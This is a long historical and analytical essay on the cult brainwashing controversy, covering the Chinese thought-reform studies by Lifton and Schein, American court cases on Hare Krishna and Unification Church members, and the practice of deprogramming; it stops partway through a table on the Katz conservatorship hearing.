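# The Cult Brainwashing Controversy and Whether Intensive Influence Can Override a Person's Agreement

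## The question of overridden agreement and the terms needed to discuss it

The cult brainwashing controversy is a dispute over how new religious movements, the neutral term for the groups that critics call cults, win and keep their members. It began in the United States in the 1970s and soon reached Britain and other countries. Parents whose grown children had left college or a job for the Unification Church or the Hare Krishnas came to believe that the group had overridden the child's will, and many called this brainwashing. The journalist Edward Hunter had introduced that Cold War term into English in 1950, writing about Communist China, and in popular use it meant a method of replacing a person's beliefs against their will. Scholars who interviewed people released from the Chinese programme chose narrower terms. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called it thought reform. The psychologist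 Edgar Schein wrote of coercive persuasion, meaning a change of belief in someone whom physical, social or psychological forces keep from leaving. Psychologists, sociologists and judges spent the next two decades arguing over whether anything similar happened in groups whose members were physically free to leave, and researchers who study persuasion by AI now face a similar problem.

A dispute between Merylee Kreshour and her mother over the Hare Krishna movement reached a New York court. Kreshour was working as a secretary in the summer of 1974 when she became interested in the movement. She went to meetings, decided to join and moved into the temple. According to the judge, John J. Leahy, she prayed and chanted from before four in the morning until about 8:30, then sold magazines and collected donations, ate two meals a day and went to bed at 7:30. She gave the money to the movement, which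 fed, clothed and housed her. On 3 August 1976 her mother and others seized her on a street in Queens and put her through four days of deprogramming. Deprogramming is an attempt to make someone give up a group's beliefs, and in its original form it followed abduction and confinement. Kreshour remained a devotee and complained that her mother had kidnapped her. Her mother testified that the real crime was a "mental kidnapping" by the movement, and that she had taken her daughter to restore her "free will".

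The grand jury declined to indict the mother and instead indicted the movement and the temple's supervisor of women for unlawful imprisonment. The prosecutors conceded that Kreshour had entered voluntarily and that nobody had used force on her or physically stopped her from leaving. They argued that the movement had obtained her consent by deception and then held her by intimidation and mind control. Leahy dismissed the indictment in 1977. He found no evidence of any false promise, held that the constitution protected the religious discipline she had accepted, and added that neither brainwashing nor mind control is a crime in itself. His ruling did not depend on the mother being wrong about her daughter's mind, since he was willing to suppose that constant chanting might leave a person unable to reason and might even destroy healthy brain cells.

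The daughter's position was, in effect, "I chose this", and her mother's was "they made you". Their dispute raises the question of when a person's agreement is still their own after others have influenced it. The daughter's word doesn't settle this, because her mother can reply that a daughter whose will had been replaced would say the same thing. The daughter can reply that, on her mother's theory, nothing she says could ever count. Getting further requires knowing exactly what the mother is alleging.

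### Four claims in one word

People who said "brainwashed" usually meant one or more of four things: recruiters deceived the convert about what they were joining, something impaired the convert's ability to judge, the group made leaving too hard, or the convert's values changed through a process they would have refused. Any one of these can be true without the others. The prosecutors in Queens combined at least three of them in a single theory.

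Deception is the easiest to investigate, since it concerns what recruiters told people and when. Good evidence would be a group's own instructions to hide its name from newcomers, matching accounts from recruits who have never met, or recruits leaving when they learn the truth. Evidence against it would be that a recruit attended meetings under the group's own name and saw the daily regimen before moving in. Leahy cited an old New York case in which a woman sailed for Panama to work as a governess and learned on the way that the job was in a brothel. Her judgement was sound but based on false information. The California Supreme Court later let the Molko suit against the Unification Church go forward on a theory of fraud. But a recruit who learns the truth after three weeks and stays seems to have ratified the decision, unless those weeks affected their ability to choose, in which case the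 complaint is no longer only about deception.

Impaired capacity is a claim about the convert's mind at the time. The best evidence would come from testing the same people before, during and after membership, and comparing them with people who sleep and eat as little for secular reasons. Evidence that members reason normally, or that most people who go through the same programme decline to join, would count against the claim. For *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, an article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, researchers interviewed and tested 50 members and former members of various groups. Some feared deprogramming, some had returned to their group after it, and the rest had left with or without it. The researchers found no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense, but a person can be exhausted, frightened or infatuated without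 meeting that legal standard. The subjects had also approached the researchers over the issue of deprogramming.

The law already treats impaired capacity as a question of incompetence, and both sides in the New York case knew this. Prosecutors argued that Edward Shapiro, a second devotee in the case, could not consent because a Massachusetts court had appointed his mother as conservator. Leahy replied that she was conservator of his property and had no authority over his person. According to Back to Godhead, the Hare Krishna movement's own magazine, the district attorney's office had also tried to have both devotees committed to mental institutions.

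Exit costs are what a member would lose or suffer by leaving, such as the loss of friends, income, identity or hope of salvation. A person can join freely and still face high exit costs. In *In God's Name*, the sociologist Eileen Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy had come to her group through a yoga class, and she told Barker that the group's ideology suited the way she already thought. Over time the group detached her from her family and former friends, and it separated members who grew too close to each other by sending them to different parts of the world. She came to believe that she had nowhere else to go. If her account is right, she joined much more freely than she stayed.

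Members who want to leave and don't would be evidence for this claim, as would higher rates of leaving among members who kept a job or friends outside. Large numbers of people who leave unaided count against it. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* found that 23 of 66 former members reported serious emotional problems after leaving, though the former members seemed to have stabilized after an average of 3.8 years. Leaving can therefore be painful, but a study of leavers cannot show how many people exit costs deterred, since those people are still inside. Marriages and careers have exit costs too, so calling them a wrong requires showing something more, for instance that the group deliberately raised them or hid them from newcomers.

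The claim about values is the hardest of the four. Even if recruiters told no lies and the convert was rested, clear-headed and free to leave, the convert may hold a cultivated commitment, meaning a sincere commitment that someone else deliberately produced. Producing one is not wrong in itself, since parents and teachers do it all the time. The complaint is that the person would have refused the process if someone had plainly described it beforehand. Evidence for this can come from letters, diaries and old friends, which can show what the person wanted before, and from recruiters' efforts to hide how they steered people. The claim is weaker if the person went looking for change. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, the sociologist James T. Richardson argues that most participants were seekers who used the groups to change themselves as they had planned.

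Barker defined choice in terms a researcher can observe. On her definition, a person chooses when they can foresee at least two options and draw on "previously formed values and interests" to decide between them. If converts' earlier lives help to predict who joins, they brought something of their own to the decision. I think the definition works well against the idea that a technique can suddenly convert someone.

 

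But if a person's values shift only a little each week, each week's decision draws on values formed the week before, so every step passes the test.

Testimony is also of limited help here. Contented members approve of the process using values it gave them, and deprogrammed former members condemn it after going through a second intense process. Richardson observes that a deprogramming more or less counts as successful when the person comes to accept that the group had brainwashed them.

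### Counting who joined and who stayed

Because individual testimony is easy to discount, much of the dispute was about numbers. In a hypothetical example, a movement invites 1,000 young people to a residential weekend, and a researcher learns what became of all of them two years later.

| What became of the guest | Number | Say recruiters deceived them | Who usually meets them |
|---|---|---|---|
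| Went home, never joined | 920 | nobody asks | nobody |
| Joined, still a member | 20 | 1 | sociologists who visit the group |
| Joined, left, sought treatment | 10 | 9 | clinicians |
| Joined, left, sought no help | 50 | 5 | hardly anyone |

The joining rate is the share of people exposed to a group who join it, here 80 of 1,000, or 8 percent. The retention rate is the share of recruits who are still members after a stated time, here 20 of 80, or 25 percent after two years. The two are easy to confuse. The Harvard Crimson's *Panelists Dispute Charges of Krishna Brainwashing* (1976) reports that Kirtanananda Swami, a Hare Krishna leader, told a panel that three-fourths of the people who come to the movement leave, and joked, "We're not very good at brainwashing if that's what we're doing." If he meant converts, he was describing retention, but if he meant visitors, he was claiming that a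 quarter of them joined, which would be a remarkably high joining rate.

A low joining rate is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can resist the method. Barker tested that claim directly. If the environment of a Unification Church workshop were enough by itself, every guest would have joined, but about nine in ten did not. The low rate is much weaker evidence about the 80 people in the table who did join, since a drug that works on one patient in twelve still works on that patient. It is not evidence about deception either, because recruiters can lie to a thousand people and convince only eighty. Retention is mainly evidence about exit costs, but high retention could mean either that members feel trapped or that they are happy.

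Neither rate means much without a comparison group. If a mainstream church ran a similar weekend and also gained 8 percent of its guests, the movement's methods would look ordinary. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, uses suicide as an example. When newspapers report two or three suicides in a new religion, readers wonder what the group did to its members, but newspapers don't mention when a person who died by suicide was Anglican. The group's suicide rate should be compared with the rate among people of similar age and background outside it. If the outside rate were twice as high, one might ask what about the movement protected its members.

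The groups being compared must be alike, and selection effects can make them differ. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because people chose, or were chosen, to be in the group under study. Guests who accept an invitation to a religious weekend are already more curious than those who decline, so some of the 80 might have joined a religion anyway. Selection also distorts descriptions of the group, because different observers meet different people. In the table, a clinician would hear of deception from nine in ten patients, while a sociologist among the current members would hear of it from one in twenty. Among all 80 who joined, the figure is 15, or about 19 percent, so both observers could report honestly on everyone they had met and still be far from the overall rate.

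### The parties and the people each of them met

Parents' organisations were among the first to form. In England, FAIR (Family, Action, Information, Rescue) started in 1976 and focused on the Unification Church. In North America, the two secular organisations with the largest networks were the Cult Awareness Network and the American Family Foundation, as long-standing insiders recall in *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement*. Unlike researchers, members of these organisations had known the converts beforehand, and they had watched the change from outside. They also heard mostly from other families in distress, because families at ease with a child's new faith had no reason to call. Barker, who by then opposed FAIR, describes one of its meetings at which four former members of such groups declined to say that they had been brainwashed. They had liked the ideas and the enthusiasm,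 and later grew disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman in the audience shouted, "We don't want to hear this."

Clinicians, among whom the psychologist Margaret Singer became the best known, treated former members who were suffering and heard details of life inside the groups that current members would not tell a visitor. These patients had sought help, and many had been deprogrammed, which matters when interpreting their accounts. In the study of Unification Church dropouts, most former members kept a notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs, while the deprogrammed ones took a more negative view. *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience* (Lewis, 1986) reports a survey of 154 former members of controversial movements, in which hostile attitudes correlated closely with exposure to the anti-cult movement. The correlation is consistent with former members learning the brainwashing account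 from their rescuers, but also with those whom a group had hurt most seeking out people who would believe them.

Sociologists mostly studied current members, which required the movement's permission. Barker's access began when a young Unificationist, worried that another sociologist was relying on the press and a disaffected former member, asked whether she would do a study herself. She held out for about two years, until she had independent funding and a full membership list from which to draw a random sample. Then she interviewed members for eight hours or more at a time, sent questionnaires to them and to control groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks. This was far more systematic than anything her opponents had, but she still depended on her hosts, and she says members generally stress the good points and keep quiet about embarrassing ones. Critics called her a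 cult apologist. In 1988 she opened Inform, an information service supported by the British Home Office, which made her a participant in the dispute she was studying.

Only the religious groups could have counted everyone who came to them. They had good reason to present contented converts and, when accused of mind control, to publicize how many people left. Richardson argues that the brainwashing account served nearly everyone else: it spared parents the thought that a child had rejected them, gave former members an excuse for a decision they regretted, and provided deprogrammers with a legal defence. That is a fair warning about motives, but a movement facing indictment benefits just as much when members say "I chose this", and an account can be true even if it benefits the people who give it.

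Barker (2001), in *Watching for Violence*, sorts the organisations that watch new religions by the question each exists to answer. Some ask what harm the religions do, some whether their doctrines are false, and some how society mistreats them. She compares asking the first kind about new religions to asking a divorce lawyer about marriage. Her table describes her own kind, the research-oriented groups, as neutral and as the only kind that tests its claims by comparison, though her opponents would probably not have accepted this description.

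Judges met the fewest converts of all, and only those who were the subject of legal action. They heard the converts' accounts through lawyers arguing for one side, and jurors had their own opinions. Richardson reports that 43 percent of 1,000 New York residents surveyed before the tax trial of Sun Myung Moon, the Unification Church's founder, agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion into a cult. A court must also answer the question in the statute. Leahy had to decide whether anyone had restrained Merylee Kreshour within the meaning of the New York Penal Law. The charge did not cover whether the temple had changed what she valued, or whether she would have agreed to that change in the summer of 1974.

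## Thought reform in Chinese prisons and Korean War camps, 1950 to 1961

In *The history of brainwashing*, the historian Daniel Pick credits Edward Hunter with popularising the word "brainwashing" more than with coining it. Hunter was a reporter who, Pick writes, had worked in American intelligence during the Second World War and with the CIA afterwards. His September 1950 article in the Miami News was headlined "'Brain-Washing' Tactics Force Chinese Into Ranks of Communist Party", according to History News Network's *Remembering Brainwashing*. Time magazine reported that he had heard a Chinese friend use the phrase *hsi nao*, "wash brain", about the new government's methods. The government itself usually called them *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, which scholars translate as thought reform, and applied them in universities, offices, peasant organisations and prisons. The first people Hunter described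 as brainwashed were Chinese citizens, and Americans became alarmed for themselves when captured American soldiers began to speak against their own side.

The word "brainwashing" then spread well beyond China. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958) records a consultation with Hunter. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton mentions a prominent American woman who came home from Moscow claiming that the Russians brainwashed expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth, and segregationists who blamed left-wing brainwashing for the Supreme Court's support of racial equality. Lifton thought such talk reflected a false belief in an irresistible, almost magical method of total control. He thought it equally wrong to say that American correspondents had imagined the whole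 thing.

### What American prisoners did in Korea

Bryn Mawr College's *Brainwashing* recounts that prisoners in the Chinese-run camps signed petitions calling for an end to the war and recorded messages to their families. Some confessed to germ warfare. After the armistice of 1953, twenty-one Americans refused to go home. American authorities feared that the returning prisoners might need psychiatric care and arranged for a psychiatrist to interview each of them before he reached the United States. Edgar Schein, then an Army research psychologist, went to give the men tests but found little time to do so, and used the interviews to study how the camps had worked.

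Chinese captors asked prisoners for very little at first. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) describes how they got a man to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share the list in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. It quotes Edgar Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most collaborated by doing things that seemed trivial to them. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker add that the Chinese undermined the social structure of the prisoner group, and that most collaboration involved no change of political belief. They thought the indoctrination had largely failed but the social control had succeeded.

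The twenty-one Americans who stayed behind are weak evidence of conversion. They were a tiny share of the several thousand who survived captivity, and any who had informed on other prisoners had reason to fear a court martial whatever they thought of Communism. Schein and his co-authors did not try to explain these cases because they thought doing so properly would take a study at least as long as their own.

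In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions* (1957), Albert Biderman studied Air Force men from whom the Chinese had sought false confessions. He sorted the captors' methods into eight types: isolating the prisoner, monopolising his attention, exhausting him, threatening him, granting occasional favours, displaying total power over him, degrading him and enforcing trivial demands. He saw compliance as the purpose of all of them. A captor can use a signed confession for propaganda whether or not the signer believes it.

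The CIA commissioned Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff of Cornell University to find out whether the Communists had discovered new methods. They finished their report in April 1956 and concluded that the interrogators relied on traditional police techniques, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. A version appeared that August in a medical journal as Hinkle and Wolff (1956), *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the States"*. Schein and his co-authors likewise found no evidence that Soviet or Chinese interrogators had drawn on Pavlov's work on conditioning. They found that Soviet police isolated a prisoner and wanted a confession to use at his trial, while the Chinese put him in a cell with people further along in their own reform and wanted him to change.

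Intelligence agencies funded more than one of these projects. Schein thanked an officer of the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a CIA front, for consistent support. That funding does not discredit the finding that the Communists had no secret technique, since an agency looking for a new weapon had no obvious reason to want that answer.

### Lifton's interviews in Hong Kong

Lifton had served as an Air Force psychiatrist and sailed home with a group of the returning prisoners. In January 1954 he stopped in Hong Kong for what he expected to be a short visit, met people who had just left China, and stayed for seventeen months. He interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had gone through thought reform, mostly in universities or special "revolutionary colleges". Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries, and the rest included businessmen,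 journalists and two physicians. He usually spent fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release, and he visited many of them again three or four years later.

He divided the Westerners' experience into twelve steps, using as his main examples a French physician he called Dr. Vincent, who had spent three and a half years in prison, and a Catholic priest he called Father Luca. The process began with an assault on identity. Officials told Vincent that he was not really a doctor and that his profession was a cloak for spying. He wore chains, and his cellmates put him through "struggles", sessions in which they accused and humiliated him. Everyone around him treated his guilt as certain, and in time he began to feel guilty without knowing of what. His captors then required him to denounce friends and colleagues, which gave him something real to be ashamed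 of. Prisoners at this stage thought of suicide or lost touch with reality. Luca, for example, believed for a while that his consul was visiting the prison.

Officials usually eased a prisoner's treatment when he was close to breaking. One priest, brought before the judges on Christmas Day, found a sunlit room, cigarettes and tea, and thought his own mother could not have been kinder. The judge told him that a really good confession would close his case. Most prisoners had been confessing to invented crimes since their first days or weeks in prison, because they could see that only people who confessed survived, and kindness made them try harder. The officials rejected the inventions and taught the prisoners to redescribe real events from "the people's standpoint", which treated a casual remark about approaching Communist troops as passing intelligence. Group study extended the guilt to the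 prisoner's whole life. One priest had a servant who made his bed, and an instructor asked him whether he believed in serving others and then who made the bed.

Luca produced what Lifton describes as millions of words of self-accusation, but his final confession was two short paragraphs about an "espionage" relationship with another priest and "illegal" church activities, the same two crimes the officials had picked out at the start. By the end Luca was trying to get a Chinese priest to confess too, and Vincent was again teaching medicine, now as a sympathetic student of Communism. Lifton called this rebirth, but he thought it modified the earlier self rather than replacing it.

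The great strength of Lifton's interviews is that his subjects' memories were fresh. But he had no comparison group, and he discussed guilt, shame and identity with subjects who showed an interest, so some of them may have used his vocabulary in their accounts. Vincent had heard the image of death and rebirth from his captors, so at least that did not come from Lifton.

In chapter 22 of the book, Lifton turned from China to what he called ideological totalism and listed eight features of a totalist environment. The examples below come from prisoners whom Lifton or Schein's group studied.

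| Feature | What it means | Example from the prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Others control what a person reads, hears and says, and in time what they tell themselves | Officials withheld letters or passed on only the unfavourable ones |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events so that the feelings they planned seem to arise spontaneously | The judge's tea and kindness on Christmas Day |
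| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or evil, and everyone must strive to be pure | Cellmates treated taking up too much room while asleep as a political fault |
| Cult of confession | Confessing becomes an end in itself and is never complete | A priest found that each admission brought a demand for another |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain | A missionary who had granted that the government was infallible could not call it unjust |
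| Loading the language | Stock phrases take the place of thought | Every non-Communist Westerner was an "imperialist" |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, the person must reinterpret the experience | Prisoners learned to remember ordinary conversation as spying |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist | An inspector told a prisoner that one road led to life and the other to death |

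Lifton meant his list of eight features as criteria for judging any environment. The features describe a setting, so finding all eight in a group would not show what the group had done to anyone in it. They can also be present to different degrees, and the list sets no threshold. In a preface to the 1989 edition, Lifton recalled that as new religious movements spread in the 1970s and 1980s, he learned that deprogrammers were using the chapter with recruits. He heard that leaders of the groups were studying it too, apparently to distance themselves from what it described.

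### Schein's three stages

Schein concluded from his interviews with the soldiers that the method got compliance but seldom changed minds. The American civilians who began arriving in Hong Kong in 1953, after years in Chinese prisons, looked different. Some told reporters that they had been spies, had deserved their sentences and had been treated leniently. There was no evidence that any of them had committed the crimes, and other witnesses described the prisons as brutal. Schein and his colleagues thought that only a few of these civilians had been brainwashed, if the word meant real and lasting change in someone who had resisted it.

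They interviewed fifteen people, some three to five years after their return. They chose people who had felt the full force of the programme in prison and had either changed or successfully resisted, rather than a representative sample, and they asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses. They published very little case material because there were so few former prisoners that almost any detail would have identified someone. Readers therefore cannot check the model against the interviews.

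The group abandoned the word "brainwashing" because it suggested emptying a mind and refilling it, which did not match what the prisoners described. They defined coercive persuasion as unusually intense and prolonged persuasion in a situation from which the prisoners could not escape. The prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded", and the coercion consisted of confining them where they were exposed to the persuasion. The definition does not require a special technique or a broken mind.

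Schein adapted his three-stage model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's work on change in groups. It treats a belief as a balance of pressures. A person may think that everyone must look after themselves first because their father thought so and being generous has hurt them in the past, while guilt and a wish for affection push the other way. The first stage, unfreezing, means upsetting that balance until the person wants to change. In the prisons, officials cut a man off from outsiders, identified him by number, and made him ask permission for trivial acts, while his cellmates insisted that he was a criminal. If someone seemed close to psychosis, the authorities eased the pressure because they wanted genuine reform.

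An unfrozen prisoner wanted to change but did not necessarily know in which direction, and the second stage, changing, gave him one. His cellmates were usually Chinese prisoners who had already made acceptable confessions, and the whole cell's progress depended on convincing the newcomer. He tended to identify with someone who resembled him, perhaps in occupation or education, and to take that person's opinion of him seriously. He then learned to judge his past by new standards, under which a man could be guilty because of his friends, his class origins or his failure to support the Party. An honest search of his memory was therefore bound to turn up evidence of guilt.

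Refreezing makes the new belief stable. It has to fit with the person's other beliefs, and people whose opinions the person values have to approve of it. Cellmates gave that approval every day, but only until the prisoner went home.

### After release

If the model is right, whether a change lasts after release should depend on why the prisoner changed. Someone who confessed under physical pressure will withdraw the confession when the pressure stops, and someone who adopted a belief to please one cellmate will drop it when they part. A belief that has come to seem reasonable should last longer, especially among people who share it. Schein and his co-authors reported that some of the returned prisoners lost their new beliefs fairly soon, while others kept theirs after finding friends and information that supported them. They could not say how common either outcome was, because they had chosen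 people to study partly for how they had responded.

Lifton's figures are closer to a full count of released Westerners, because Hong Kong newspapers announced each release and he could usually arrange a meeting. In Hong Kong he classed 15 of his 25 subjects as obviously confused and divided the other ten between apparent converts and apparent resisters. After follow-up visits he regarded only one of the 25 (4 percent), a Jesuit he called Father Simon, as a truly successful convert, although the state had held these people for years and worked on them day and night. He added one or possibly two converts from the scores of other cases he had heard about. Most of the 25 now judged Communism more harshly than they had before their arrest.

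Schein and Lifton both distinguished what a prisoner said from what he believed. Schein treated confession and change of attitude as processes that could occur separately, although in most of his cases each had encouraged the other. Lifton saw pretense gradually become belief. Luca made up a spy story to satisfy his interrogators and came to believe it, and Lifton remarked that a prisoner late in the process was acting less than he thought he was. Release is a good test of whether a prisoner was only complying, since his captors can no longer punish him for speaking freely, but beliefs that faded after release may still have been sincere. When Vincent met Lifton, five days after leaving China, one of the first things he asked was whether Lifton stood on the people's side.

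Lifton also argued that most of the Westerners kept unconscious influences from their reform, even those who had turned hard against Communism. His evidence was his own psychoanalytic reading of the interviews, and it is hard to say what a former prisoner could have told him that would have counted against this claim.

### Whether captivity is essential

Captivity was not enough to produce conversion, since most of the soldiers held in Korea and nearly all of Lifton's Western subjects were captives who did not convert for good. It is harder to tell whether captivity is necessary, and applying the model to groups that do not physically confine their members depends on the answer. The closest test comes from Chinese universities and revolutionary colleges, whose students were not in cells. Lifton thought their programmes relied more on exhortation and moral appeal than the prisons did. He met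 a young woman who was still shaken by the hatred her fellow students in Peking had shown her and who wondered whether leaving had been selfish. The method could evidently cause lasting distress without a cell. But it had the whole state behind it, and nearly all of Lifton's Chinese subjects lived in Hong Kong because they had left the mainland, often in reaction to thought reform, so they could say little about how well it worked on those who stayed.

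Lifton's eight features do not include captivity, so an environment could have all eight and still let people leave. Schein's position is less clear, and later writers could read it as requiring captivity or not. His opening definition requires a situation that the person cannot escape. At the end of the chapter on the three stages, though, he writes that coercive persuasion differs from other influence in how far the target is "physically or psychologically confined" to a situation where the unfreezing continues. The "or" implies that social or psychological pressure could take the place of physical confinement. But in his example, the psychological confinement came from cellmates who watched a man around the clock, inside a prison that already held him physically.

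The broader reading attracted people who wanted to apply the model to new religious movements. An article on the website of the Cult Education Institute, an organisation critical of such groups, argues that Schein had captured what confined and unconfined programmes share. It says that the prisoners underwent intense persuasion "that they could not avoid", whereas Schein wrote of a situation from which they could not escape. Persuasion can be hard to avoid even in a place one is free to leave, and American courts later had to decide how much that difference mattered. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki revived the model in the 1990s.

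Schein's book has a chapter comparing the prisons with non-Communist institutions that most of his readers respected. The most relevant here is the monastery. A novice gives up property and most outside ties, follows a timetable that others set, confesses faults and lives among people further along the same path. But the novice asked to come in, knows roughly what the order hopes to make of him, and can leave before taking vows. Since both the prison and the monastery involve all three of Schein's stages, anyone who thinks the prison wrong and the monastery acceptable must be relying on those differences or on a view about which beliefs are good. Schein wanted to treat the prisons as one case within a general theory of influence. He even held that all influence is to some degree against a person's will, since it makes them give up something settled.

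The comparison also limits what the low rate of lasting conversion can prove about other groups. Prisoners who went home lost the people who had supported their new beliefs, while monks and members of new religious movements keep that support as long as they stay. The fading that Lifton and Schein observed after release therefore shows little about how long such beliefs last among people who remain. To find that out, someone would have to study people who were free to leave and count how many did. Schein and his co-authors made a similar point in 1961, when they wrote that their model would have to be tested through research on comparable influence in American society, where investigators could repeat their observations.

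## The brainwashing charge against new religions and the practice of deprogramming, 1971 to 2015

Schein and his co-authors had hoped that researchers would test their model on influence in American society. Parents who wanted their children back applied it there first. In 1971 a mother asked Ted Patrick, a community affairs aide to Governor Ronald Reagan of California, for help in finding her son, who had gone off with a communal Christian group called the Children of God. Members of the group had approached Patrick's own son a week earlier. Patrick pretended to join to see how the group worked. He then founded a parents' committee, FREECOG, and began taking the group's members away by force. In 1974 he joined a broader organisation, the Citizens' Freedom Foundation, which later became the Cult Awareness Network.

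Patrick thought that recruiters put newcomers into a trance with brain waves from their eyes and fingertips, and that the group could then program them. No clinician was likely to defend that theory in court. Those who took the parents' side turned to research on thought reform in Chinese prisons, and had to explain how the same process could work on people who weren't locked in.

### How clinicians adapted the prison-camp model

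Margaret Singer worked with Schein in the 1950s on psychological tests of American soldiers returning from Korea. Twenty years later she was running discussion groups for people who had left new religious movements. In *Coming Out of the Cults*, a 1979 Psychology Today article, she described their complaints, which included depression, loneliness, trouble making decisions, fear of the group and a tendency to slip back into trancelike states.

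Singer's theory, which she later developed with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, held that a set of conditions could take the place of prison guards. Organisers hide their intention to change the recruit, control the recruit's time and surroundings, and create a sense of powerlessness and dependency. They discourage old behaviour, reward new behaviour, and answer every objection from within a closed system of ideas. Singer and Ofshe argued that such programmes could do more harm than the Chinese ones, because they attacked a person's basic sense of self, while the Chinese programmes had mostly attacked political and social opinions.

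The law professor Richard Delgado made the clearest argument about consent. He argued that a recruit can think straight at the start but does not know what the group is. The group reveals the facts only as fatigue, peer pressure and induced guilt wear down the recruit's ability to weigh them, so a convert never has full knowledge and full capacity at the same time. Delgado's argument would explain why a person might stay after learning the truth, but it needs evidence of reduced capacity as well as deception.

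The parents of five Unification Church members brought the brainwashing theory to court in San Francisco in 1977. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), their lawyer alleged that the church had used deprivation of food and sleep, isolation, fear, guilt and indoctrination, which he called the tactics used on American prisoners in Korea. A psychiatrist who examined the five listed their symptoms as stock answers, poor memories of childhood, short attention spans, little knowledge of current events, and a "child-like inappropriate smile" whatever he said to them. Parents and journalists compiled similar lists. Two sociologists, Anson Shupe and David Bromley, collected ten traits that people attributed to Unificationists, including a glassy stare, a skin rash, body odour and cheap, ill-fitting clothes. Several of these traits would be expected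 in anyone who sold flowers all day with little sleep and no pay.

The sociologist Thomas Robbins, in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, objected that scholars had devised these models for institutions with the power to lock people up, whereas most new religions had no such power and lost many members who walked out. He cited a psychiatric study of Unification Church members by Marc Galanter and colleagues, in which 97 percent said that nobody had done more to discourage them from leaving than disapprove or argue a little. One percent reported that other members had limited their movements, for less than an hour. The respondents were people who had stayed, so the figures are weak evidence of how the church treated those who wanted to go. They are consistent, however, with the parents' side's general concession that members were physically free to leave.

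Robbins thought "mind control" was a leftover category for whatever people found sinister in a group but could not charge as fraud, threats or imprisonment. He considered the deception claim plausible but over-generalised. He worried that combining it with the claim that converts' free will had been destroyed let parents suggest a convert was mentally incompetent without having to prove it under the rules for civil commitment. He also thought new religions posed a real problem of social control, because they escaped ordinary regulation and governed their members almost as a state would.

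### Patrick's method and its alternatives

A deprogramming that followed Patrick's pattern began with an abduction. Parents might invite a son home for a holiday or wait for him on a street, and hired men would push him into a car. They took him to a motel room, a cabin or a relative's house, where someone guarded him constantly, even in the bathroom, and told him he would not leave until he changed his mind.

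Days of argument followed. Sylvia Buford, who worked with Patrick, described the intended stages. The deprogrammers would discredit the leader, then point out contradictions between the group's doctrine and its conduct, for example by asking how a man who exploited his followers could preach love. The captive would begin to doubt, then voice his own complaints, and finally see himself as an opponent of the group. Former members did much of the talking while parents wept or pleaded. Some deprogrammers limited their captives' food and sleep, and some destroyed pictures of the leader to provoke an emotional reaction.

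Once the captive seemed persuaded, the deprogrammers reduced the guard, often in stages, and might send him to a rehabilitation centre. One centre, Freedom Ranch in Tucson, employed people who had been deprogrammed themselves.

Deprogramming follows Schein's three stages of unfreezing, changing and refreezing. It also meets most of Singer's conditions. The important exception is that the captive knows from the first hour what his captors want him to believe.

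Patrick claimed to have taken part in over 1,000 deprogrammings by 1976 and over 2,000 by 1980. He gave his average fee as $1,500 in 1976 and $10,000 in 1979. A Seattle judge acquitted him of kidnapping in 1974, comparing him to someone who runs into the road to save a child from traffic. In 1980 a California court convicted him of conspiracy, kidnapping and false imprisonment and sentenced him to a year in prison. Robbins reports that many prosecutors and grand juries regarded abductions as family matters, and that judges and juries often accepted a "choice of evils" defence, which let parents justify a seizure if they reasonably believed the group was endangering their child.

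Deprogrammers soon took on a wider range of targets. In 1980 the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco, paid $27,000 to have her removed from political groups that included a coalition against the death penalty. She said that her captors gagged her and handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks. She did not give up her political views. Christianity Today's *And Now—Deprogramming of Christians Is Taking Place* (1983) reports at least ten incidents involving members of Maranatha Campus Ministries, a charismatic student ministry, and quotes Patrick's view that the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell "leads the biggest cult in the nation." If the brainwashing theory identified a distinctive technique, its proponents should roughly agree on which groups used that technique, but in practice deprogrammers took cases wherever a relative was alarmed enough to pay.

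Some of the practice was never violent. Robbins distinguished extra-legal abduction from deprogramming under a court order, and both from voluntary talks with a clergyman or former member. His collaborator, the psychologist Dick Anthony, proposed in the same law review issue that members attend voluntary counselling that took no side on doctrine and covered both the new religions and the person's motives for joining. A centre at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley was organising such a programme. The anti-cult movement developed its own version, exit counselling. The family usually arranges the meeting, a former member often leads it, and the person can leave at any time. Exit counselling works well when the main wrong is deception, because it supplies the missing facts. It helps less when someone cannot weigh those facts, so some parents continued to think force was necessary.

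### The Katz conservatorships

A conservatorship gives one adult legal control over the affairs of another who cannot manage them. California's probate law allowed it for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The phrase came from an 1891 statute meant mainly to protect property. The five parents or couples in Katz asked for control of their children's persons, and all five children were over 21.

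The hearing lasted more than two weeks and filled almost 1,700 pages of transcript.

| Allegation | The parents' evidence | The members' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Former members said recruiters used names such as New Educational Development to hide the church | The five largely confirmed that they had heard nothing of the church or Moon at first |
| Exhaustion | Former members described days running from 7 a.m. to about 1 a.m. | The five agreed that they lived sparely, and their psychiatrist said such hardship usually accompanies devotion |
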